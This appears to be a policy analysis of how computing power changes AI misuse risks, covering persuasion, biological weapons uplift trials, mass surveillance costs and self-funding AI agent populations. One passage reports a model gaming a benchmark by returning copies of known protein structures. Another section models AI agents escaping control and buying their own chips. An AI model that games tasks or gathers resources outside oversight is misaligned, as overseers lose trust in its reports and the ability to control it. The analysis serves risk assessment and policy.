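The rows are in different units, so an example helps to compare them. If a conversation normally moves opinion by ten points, the best later training adds about five. Model size alone adds 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so gaining the same five points would take more than a thousand times the compute.

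The training method that worked best for small models used a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a Llama model with only 8 billion weights about as persuasive as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The method uses about twelve times as much inference compute, but for a conversation with 3,000 tokens of replies, the 36,000 tokens of drafts would still cost only about two cents at the price used above.

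The most effective prompt was an instruction to give as many facts and as much evidence as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, but that is little drawback for a propagandist who doesn't care about the truth.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a study from AISI and Oxford, that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasive skill is therefore no longer scarce for anyone with access to a good model. The donations matter because they show people acting on what they heard, rather than only reporting an opinion in a survey.

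### Finding people to persuade

The participants in these experiments had agreed to read the replies, but a campaign has to find its own audience. The results are quite different when people haven't set out to discuss politics.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

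More compute would not obviously have closed that gap, because the covert chatbot was available for all eight weeks. A likely explanation is that people seldom raised the subject, or paid little attention when the argument was a side remark in an answer about something else, whereas the open conversation had their full attention for a few minutes. If so, the covert campaign lacked users' attention, and the experiment is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could change its users' politics through small hints. It covers one policy over two months, so it can't rule out larger effects on subjects that people know less about or ask about more often.

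To compare the costs roughly, suppose a campaign wants a million people to each have a 3,000-token conversation with its chatbot. Assume also that the advertising needed to attract each person costs $1, an invented figure.

| Model | Compute | Advertising | Compute as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model | $1,600 | $1 million | 0.2% |
| The same, choosing among 12 drafts | $19,000 | $1 million | 2% |
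| Model at $5 per million tokens, 12 drafts | $180,000 | $1 million | 15% |

With the small model, doubling the price of compute would reduce the campaign's million conversations by about 2,000. A change in the price of chips would have a noticeable effect only in the last row, and the campaign could avoid it by switching to a small model trained for persuasion, as in the second row.

Automated posting on social media avoids the cost of advertising but needs accounts that other people see. The accounts in the Brexit botnet posted about five messages each. A model could have written five hundred for each account for very little money, but platforms look for accounts that post at that rate, and ordinary users don't follow many strangers. Campaigns also compete for attention, much as cryptocurrency miners compete for a fixed payout. If one campaign doubles its output, it may gain attention at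 the expense of the rest, but if they all do, people still have the same number of hours to read.

A company with a popular chatbot, or a government that controls one, already has an audience. An effect equivalent to one percentage point across tens of millions of users could matter in a close vote, even though the effect on each person is tiny. The operator would need many chips to serve those users, but it would be running them anyway, and slanting the answers politically would take almost no extra computing power.

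## Biological and chemical weapons: knowledge, data, skill and materials

Criminals can commit fraud and spread propaganda without leaving a computer. A biological or chemical weapon is a physical object, and making one takes materials, equipment and people who can use them. An attacker has to get through roughly five stages, and compute could help with some far more than with others:

| Stage | What it mainly takes | What compute could add |
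|---|---|---|
| Idea | General scientific knowledge | A few questions to a chat model |
| Design | Specialised software, data, expert judgement | Possibly a lot, if the agent is new |
| Acquisition | Money and suppliers willing to sell | Almost nothing |
| Production | A laboratory and practised hands | Advice, and perhaps control of robots |
| Release | Engineering and testing | Some simulation, mainly for a state |

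As in the ransomware attack, the chances of success at each stage multiply, so even a perfect design can't make up for failure at another stage. Someone who copies a known agent has little designing to do. A better design could also make a successful attack more severe, but only if the attacker can manage the other four stages.

Developing biological weapons does not require large amounts of compute. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, using computers far weaker than a modern phone.

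### Chat models and biological design tools

A chat model such as Claude or ChatGPT supplies knowledge. It can explain a textbook, suggest a plan for an experiment and help work out why it failed. A biological design tool is more specialised. It learns from biological data, such as the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins or the shapes that proteins fold into, and it predicts how molecules will behave or proposes new ones. Many of these tools are protein language models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids much as a chat model learns to predict words. The tools produce scores and lists of candidate molecules, which are of little use to someone who can't make and test the molecules.

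*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of the biological models in its database, and more than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models.

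Design tools take far less compute to train than frontier language models. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), researchers including a team at AISI trained protein models with up to 3 billion weights on 315 billion tokens. Evo 2, a much larger model of DNA, has 40 billion weights and trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens. The table applies the 6ND rule to both and prices every run at $2 per chip-hour, as in the earlier table of training costs:

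| Model | Training FLOP | Cost of the final run | Astra used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | about 10²⁰ | $140 | 9 million times as much |
| Largest model by Maiwald and colleagues | 5.7 × 10²¹ | $8,000 | 165,000 times as much |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | $3.1 million | 420 times as much |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | $1.3 billion | – |

None of the three biological models comes near the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The revoked American order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for biological models, which would have covered only Evo 2. Villalobos and Atanasov found for Epoch AI that biological models grew quickly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly after that. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that training compute for the leading biological models has recently grown by a factor of two to four a year.

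General models are starting to do the same work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding on five targets. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the next amino acid in little-studied proteins better than every open protein language model in the comparison. If this continues, the compute behind frontier models will matter more for biological design than the table implies. However, the companies that own those models can refuse requests, whereas most specialised tools are free to download.

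### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

The best-known demonstration of how a design tool could be misused took very little compute. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, working with a small American drug-discovery company, reported that they had changed their software to look for molecules it predicted to be toxic instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, on the company's own server, it listed 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons.

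The researchers made none of these molecules. A molecule with a high toxicity score may turn out to be harmless, unstable or impossible to make. Anyone trying to make one would also have to obtain ingredients that governments monitor and carry out potentially lethal reactions. A team that made and tested one candidate a week would need almost 770 years to work through the list.

With ten times the compute, the software would have listed about 400,000 candidates in the same time, but the best of them would be only slightly better. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one molecule in 40,000 scores more than 4.1 standard deviations above the average, and one in 400,000 scores more than 4.6. Some of even that small gain would not be real, because prediction errors inflate the top scores more on a longer list.

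MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article on AI and biological weapons, reports that many scientists think existing controls are enough. Urbina's result partly supports this view, since production remained the hard part. It is less reassuring about states, which already employ the chemists needed for production.

### Uplift on paper and in the laboratory

AI looks very useful to beginners on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which 57 novices attempted eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores.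 The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

The largest laboratory trial gave a much less dramatic result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research non-profit Active Site ran with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions,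 and the scientists who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

The tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The success rates come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
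| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to do so. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. So AI probably helped somewhat, but by much less than fourfold.

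The trial also provides some direct evidence about compute. Participants in the AI group had unlimited tokens, and used between almost none and 1.4 million. Heavier use did not reliably predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Token use wasn't randomised, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions, but the comparison gives no sign that anyone ran short of tokens. AI agents attacking a computer network can use 100 million tokens on their own, whereas a person at a laboratory bench has to read the advice and carry it out by hand.

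### The skill that instructions leave out

A common explanation for the gap between written and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, which is skill learned through practice and hard to write down. It includes muscle memory, such as a steady hand with a pipette, and judgement, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. Some of it is spread across a team, so no one member has all of it. The history of terrorism suggests that tacit knowledge matters. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, yet its biological attacks are not known to have hurt anyone.

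Some of Hong and colleagues' observations fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. Over the eight weeks, people with access to AI came to see AI as less helpful, while people without access grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

Bad advice seems to have been at least as important on one task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, draws on the participants' chat logs and notebooks. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces and the right method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded, so most appeared to have failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested wrong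 pieces along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had received a correct plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 would have assembled the DNA, or a third instead of 16%. That is probably too optimistic, because the people who worked out the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could show a larger effect. However, the models AISI tested still struggled to design a complete loop of DNA from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (October 2026).

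Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, also think people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they separate basic techniques from expert judgement. They estimate that an unsupervised beginner can learn the basic techniques in weeks and learn to run a whole procedure in weeks to months, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills. Active Site's participants had 156 hours each, which is short by these estimates, so their low success rate is weak evidence about what a determined person could do in a year.

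Automated laboratories could also weaken the barrier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes laboratories in which AI helps plan experiments and robots carry them out under human supervision. Compute would then replace trained laboratory workers, much as it replaced the staff of the hypothetical fraud group. But robots still need supplies, and most people would have to rent time on equipment whose owner can check who they are and what they want to make.

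It is unclear how much any of this would raise the risk of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a finding of fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expect factors other than novices' laboratory skill to account for much of the risk.

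### More compute without the data

Biological data may limit design more than compute does. Maiwald and colleagues tested this by training protein models of several sizes with and without viral proteins. They then scored each model on how closely its ranking of mutations by predicted effect matched laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

The models with 3 billion weights took hundreds of times as much compute to train as those with 8 million. When trained on all the data, the larger models scored 0.196 higher on viral proteins than the smaller ones. When trained without viruses, they scored only 0.071 higher, about a third of that improvement. On other proteins, scores improved equally with or without viral training data. The benefit of extra compute on viral proteins therefore depended largely on having viral data.

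The researchers repaired the gap with very little compute by training the models further on the missing viral proteins. Restoring the largest model's overall performance took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is about $80 of chip time and 0.4% of the compute used to train the model. So leaving data out of an open-weight model does little to stop someone who has the data and knows how to use it. Larger models took more compute to repair, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this could become a real obstacle for much larger ones.

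Language models show a similar pattern. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion weights. The model did worse on questions about that subject but kept its other abilities. According to a summary by Maiwald and colleagues, undoing the filtering took up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens. Filtering is therefore much harder to undo than safeguards that developers add after training, which take only a few hundred steps to remove. But 10,000 steps would still cost less than $100 if someone had already collected suitable text.

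Keeping a finished design tool private may not stop others from building a similar one. For *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), researchers at AISI and SecureBio asked coding agents to rebuild three published tools. Each agent had 12 hours on one modest chip, the original training data, and either the full paper or just its summary. On the two simpler tools, the best attempts matched or beat the originals on the chosen measure, and the open-weight Kimi K3 came within a few per cent of both. Attempts cost an average of $13 for one tool and $19 for the other.

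No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got high scores on it by returning copies of known protein structures, which was not the task. The best genuine attempt, by Claude Opus 5, reached 60% of the original tool's score and produced an unnaturally narrow range of shapes. More compute might have helped, since Muthupandiyan and colleagues expect larger tools to need much more of it. In every case, though, the agents started with data that others had collected.

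### Restricting data and checking DNA orders

If data is the scarcer input, governments could restrict it instead of chips. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest would cover the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. The highest would cover data that could teach a model how to make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity. Approved researchers would run their software on sensitive data inside secure facilities instead of taking copies away. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data controls may be among the most effective measures left because compute and coding skill are now so widely available.

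The proposal concentrates on new data, because nobody can withdraw data that is already public. It also assumes that a model needs closely related data to gain a dangerous ability. Maiwald and colleagues' results mostly support this, since their models did not learn to handle the excluded viruses well from training on other proteins. But Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some models predict from ordinary sequences alone how well viruses will spread, and that their scheme would need revision if models could generalise that well. Because restrictions would also slow vaccine research, Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a major outbreak.

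Materials are another point of control. Researchers commonly order DNA from companies that make it to a given sequence. Many of these companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, check the customer's identity and have a person review anything suspicious. This screening takes place at the point where a digital design becomes a physical substance, and an attacker whose order is refused cannot get around the refusal by renting more chips. Licences and watch lists play a similar role for the ingredients of chemical weapons.

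AI could make DNA screening less reliable. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign hazardous proteins so that some screening software missed them. Before publishing, they helped the companies update the software, which then caught most of the redesigned versions. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a commentary on five cases in which scientists used Claude for risky biology, lists DNA screening among the gaps in American regulation. Those scientists were already trained, so a check on ability would not have stopped them, but a check on what they ordered might have.

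### Ten times the compute

Ten times the compute for running AI models would make almost no difference to a novice. The heaviest AI user in Active Site's trial used about $7 of tokens in eight weeks, at a price of $5 per million. Spending ten times as much would have bought more advice from the same models, with the same kinds of mistakes. A better model could help a novice considerably, but a company, not the novice, would have paid to train it. The novice would still need a laboratory and supplies, which Active Site provided to everyone in its trial.

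An expert team could make better use of AI. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a written test in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model's help and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable. Extra compute would let such a team generate more candidates or adapt an open design tool, but it could already do both cheaply. It would then have to test the results in a laboratory that can run only a limited number of experiments. Ten times the compute would probably help the team less than a good source of unpublished data or a colleague who had done the work before.

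States are the most likely to benefit from more computing power, because they can supply the necessary knowledge, data, skill and materials. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter a state programme. A state could also run its own experiments to produce the data that a design model needs, much as nuclear tests made fast computers more useful to weapons designers.

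Training a model with ten times Evo 2's compute would cost about $31 million at the prices above, which many governments could afford. Export controls might delay such a run or make it more expensive. Nobody knows how much more dangerous the resulting weapon would be, because no test yet links a model's scores on protein prediction to its capacity to cause harm.

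## Surveillance and large numbers of AI agents: harms that grow with computing power

Some harms can rise almost in proportion to compute because they require no laboratory testing. A state weapons programme would still have to test its designs even with ten times the compute, but a government that uses a model to read private messages can read about twice as many with twice as many chips. The harm can keep rising until the government runs out of data or of people to act on the results. Mostly states and very large organisations could cause such harms, because few others hold data on millions of people or could use the labour of large numbers of AI agents.

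### How many copies a cluster can run

Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, so the rule of two FLOP per weight applies only to these active parameters, N. If each copy handles r tokens a second, a cluster that delivers F useful FLOP per second can run

copies = F / (2 × N × r)

Suppose F is 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which is about what 500 H100s deliver at 40% of their peak speed. A copy with 10¹¹ active parameters running at 50 tokens a second needs 10¹³ FLOP per second, so the cluster can run 20,000 copies. At October 2026 prices, those chips would rent for about $1 million a month.

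In practice the cluster would run far fewer than 20,000 copies, because that figure counts only the tokens a copy writes, and most copies read much more than they write. A copy that reads eight tokens for each one it writes needs nine times the arithmetic, so the cluster could run only about 2,200 of them.

Memory lowers the number further. To write one token, a chip has to fetch every active weight from its memory. An H100 can fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so if the active weights take up 50 GB (10¹¹ weights at four bits each), it can write at most 67 tokens a second for a single copy, although its arithmetic units could manage about 2,000. Operators get around this by running many copies together, since one fetch of the weights can serve them all. By the formulas in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running the open-weight Kimi K2.6 writes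 over 500 times as many tokens when it serves 870 users at once as when it serves one. A large operator therefore gets many more tokens from each chip than someone who runs a single copy.

Each copy also has its own working record of what it has read, which the chip must fetch again for every new token. Epoch AI estimated that the newest Nvidia chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could together generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens to read. They could generate only 500 million a second if each request contained 128,000, as requests from AI agents on long tasks can.

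The number of human workers that a company's AI models can match depends on how the work is measured. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that in 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models (each newer chip counts as the number of H100s it can replace). GPT-5 handled about 19 trillion tokens a day on these chips. A person thinking at 380 words a minute goes through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so by that measure GPT-5 did the work of 80 million people. But on software tasks, it needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million people. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million, and it covers only tasks that the model could do.

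### Reading every message

Governments have long collected more information than they could read. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, receives about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. Agents of the immigration agency ICE search the database of these reports about a million times a year, so a report may go unread until somebody searches for the person it names. If an average report is 2,000 tokens long, a model that costs $0.10 per million tokens could read a year's reports for $800, and one that costs $5 per million could read them for $40,000.

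Reading private messages and calls is a larger job, but still cheap. Suppose that 300 million people each write or speak 20,000 tokens a day (an invented figure) on their phones and computers. Reading it all at 380 words a minute would take 25 million people working full time. The cheaper model could do it for $600,000 a day, or about $220 million a year, plus the cost of transcribing the calls.

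By making text cheap to read, language models also weaken an old distinction in privacy law between metadata, such as who called whom and when, and the content of what people said. The EU's Court of Justice had suggested that collecting metadata is less intrusive. *New Data Security Requirements and the Proceduralization of Mass Surveillance Law* (2025), which discusses European law as it stood around 2015, disputes this, partly because metadata are easier to analyse. Language models have removed much of that difference. An official can now ask a model which people seem unhappy with the government instead of guessing which keywords a dissident might use. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites earlier work that warned of this use.

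### Watching every camera

Video takes much more compute than text. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, host Dwarkesh Patel estimated in March 2026 the cost of having a model look at footage from every security camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame, and an open-weight model that costs $0.10 per million tokens read.

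At one frame every ten seconds and 1,000 tokens per frame, a camera produces about 3.15 billion tokens a year. Processing them at $0.10 per million tokens costs $315 per camera, or $31.5 billion a year for 100 million cameras. Human guards would cost far more. If each guard could watch ten screens, covering every camera day and night would take about 42 million people working 40-hour weeks.

The cost of the hardware supports the estimate. The cameras would produce 10 billion tokens a second. I assume that a cheap model that can describe images has 10 billion active parameters. Processing the tokens would then take 2 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP per second, which would require about 500,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. Renting that many for a year would cost $12 billion at October's price. Patel's figure is of the same order of magnitude, and it also has to cover the hosting company's other costs.

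Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold a year, which is somewhat slower than the recent 13-fold decline that Roodman measured. The result depends heavily on that rate:

| Yearly fall in price | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $32 billion | $11 billion | $3.5 billion | $390 million |
| Tenfold | $32 billion | $3.2 billion | $320 million | $3 million |

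At either rate, a rich government could afford the system within a few years, though prices may not fall so smoothly. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. It expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models. Describing a street scene needs only a small model, so the shortage would probably affect this job less than most.

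A government could also reduce the cost today by skipping frames in which nothing moves. If one frame in twenty showed any activity, the cost would fall to about $1.6 billion. But the original plan of analyzing one frame every ten seconds would miss many brief events, and analyzing ten frames a second would cost a hundred times as much.

### Data, law and people to act

The camera estimate leaves out how the government would get the pictures. Many American cameras belong to shops, offices and households that do not share their recordings with the police. Federal agencies can buy some of the missing data. Community Networks' *Flock Off!* discusses Flock Safety, which has built large databases of people's movements using licence-plate readers. It also discusses how agencies use privately collected data to get around constitutional protections.

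Gaps in coverage matter even in heavily watched places. New York's police say their system draws on the world's largest networks of cameras, licence-plate readers and radiation sensors. In December 2024, the man suspected of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson in the city still reached Pennsylvania. WBUR (2024), a Boston radio station, reports that police arrested him five days after the killing, when a customer in a McDonald's recognised him. More chips probably would not have helped much once he was beyond the city's cameras.

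American law restricts data collection less than one might expect. Dwarkesh Podcast argues that people have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank, phone company or email provider, so the government can obtain it in bulk without a warrant. This goes too far, because in 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for records of where a person's phone had been. But officials have also secretly interpreted the law broadly. For years, with the approval of a secret court, the National Security Agency used a 2001 law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation to collect phone records nationwide.

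A company can refuse to supply its model for surveillance. Anthropic prohibits the use of its AI for mass surveillance, which led to a public dispute with the US defence secretary in early 2026, according to WBUR (2026). The military still used Anthropic's AI in a major operation in the Middle East. Refusal can keep the best models out of a surveillance system, but it can't prevent the camera project, because that needs only an open-weight model.

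Somebody has to act on the results a surveillance system produces. Suppose 3,000 people in a population of 300 million are planning violence, and a model flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It correctly flags 2,970 people and wrongly flags about 300,000. If each case takes an investigator ten hours, checking them all would keep about 1,700 investigators busy for a year. More compute could reduce this work by letting a better model read another 100,000 tokens about each flagged person, which would cost about $150,000 in total at $5 per million tokens. That would help only if the data contained evidence that distinguished the people planning violence from the rest.

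A government willing to punish innocent people needs fewer investigators, and it may need none for minor offences. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) describes a future system that would work like a speed camera for any rule, recognising people's faces and fining them immediately. According to the article, such systems would discourage dissent and social change as well as crime. China has over 600 million surveillance cameras and increasingly uses AI to analyse the footage.

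The need for human staff has also protected people from their governments, because staff can refuse orders. Patel gives the example of the East German border guards who refused to shoot when crowds crossed the Berlin Wall in 1989. An obedient AI system would remove that protection from any work it took over. But it could not detain anyone by itself, so compute adds most to the power of a state that already has a large police force.

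### Agents that pay for their own chips

An AI system outside anyone's control can act only while running on a chip. For this reason, *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) counts only active systems as members of an AI population. Copying the weights enlarges the population only if it leads to another running system that can help create more. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) defines one AI "instance" as a fixed amount of compute, so by that definition population size is a measure of compute.

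Such a population could grow only if its members earned enough to pay for more chips. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* uses the term "yield" for the number of new instances that one instance's resources can finance in a cycle. In the simplest case, where every instance must be paid for again each month, the population after t months is

n(t) = n(0) × yᵗ

where y is the yield, or monthly earnings per copy divided by the monthly cost of running one. The population grows if y is above one and shrinks if it is below.

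The 500-chip cluster supported about 2,200 copies that both read and write, or roughly four per H100, so each copy costs about $450 a month. If a copy earns $540 a month, the yield is 1.2, and 1,000 copies become about 8,900 in a year. If the price of chips doubles and earnings stay the same, the yield falls to 0.6, and only two copies are left after a year. The price of compute can therefore determine whether a population that has to pay for its own compute survives. The same doubling would cost the hypothetical fraud group with human staff about 3% of what it steals.

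Growth at 20% a month could not continue for long, because the copies would compete for the same paid work or victims. Earnings per copy would fall until they only just covered the cost of the chips. Cheaper chips would then allow more copies, but would help less and less if the copies ran out of ways to earn money.

Starting such a population is also expensive if the model is large. Running Kimi K3 takes about 24 H100s, or $47,000 a month, whether for one copy or a hundred. *Ecology of AI Agents* argues that collaboration also creates a population threshold for takeoff, because agents working together can achieve things they could not achieve separately. If that is right, limiting compute could matter more than the price of compute alone suggests, because even a modest limit could keep a population below the size at which growth begins.

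Compute does more to limit how large an uncontrolled population of AI agents could become than to prevent one from starting. At four copies per H100, a million copies would need about 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, so the system would probably have to get many of these chips from companies that keep track of their machines. A hundred copies would need only about 25 H100s, which many ordinary customers rent.

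### Coordination and physical force

Thousands of copies of an AI agent are easy to use when each can work alone, for example by reading a different person's messages. A single large project is harder, because somebody has to divide up the work, check it and combine the results. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the top 1% of daily users of its coding agent Codex within the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, across several agents at once. At 60 hours per person, 20,000 copies working around the clock would need 8,000 people to direct them. This is an upper estimate, because agents can direct one another and will probably need less supervision as they improve. But for an organisation with only a few skilled managers, coordination could become the bottleneck long before chips do.

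Compute also limits some military uses more than others. As with civilian surveillance, an army with more chips can sort more intercepted messages and satellite pictures, but its ability to act on the results depends on how many aircraft, missiles and soldiers it has. A drone swarm needs some compute in every drone, but the small boards that Ukraine's forces already use are enough to run a simple targeting model. The size of the swarm is more likely to depend on how many drones, batteries and explosives a country can make. More compute could still make each drone more effective by improving the swarm's coordination.

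### Which countries have the chips

The world's AI chips add up to 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Those shares of the world total come to about 12.3 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 1.7 million for China.

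Estimates of China's total compute vary because part of its supply is illegal. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 H100-equivalents by then, about a third of China's total, but the number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent capacity abroad, which ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and projects to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, though the November rule against remote access could reduce that.

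China is unlikely to make up the difference with its own chips soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite pictures of rooftop cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents (range 36,000 to 141,000). The largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

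The table shows how many copies each could run, using the earlier example of a model with 10¹¹ active parameters that reads eight tokens for each one it writes. These are upper limits, because memory may allow fewer copies and the owner may also use the chips for other work.

| Who has the chips | H100-equivalents | Copies at most |
|---|---|---|
| A gang spending $47,000 a month | 24 | 110 |
| A gang spending $1 million a month | 500 | 2,200 |
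| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 | 360,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 5 million |
| Everyone in China | 1.7 million | 7.6 million |
| Everyone in the United States | 12.3 million | 55 million |

China has about 3,400 times as many chips as the richer gang, but it is more likely to run short of them because it has uses for millions of copies of an AI agent. The gang would run out of victims, bank accounts or managers before it ran out of chips.

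The shortage's effect on Chinese surveillance depends on what the government wants to process. If 1.4 billion people each produced 20,000 tokens of messages and calls a day, a model with 10 billion active parameters could process them all on about 16,000 H100s, a fifth of the capacity at Horinger. Analyzing one frame every ten seconds from each of 600 million cameras would take about 3 million H100s, more than all the AI chips in China. Less precise arithmetic or a smaller model could cut that severalfold, but the project would still compete with Chinese companies for scarce chips. Export controls may delay video surveillance on this scale, but they came too late to stop the government from reading everyone's messages.
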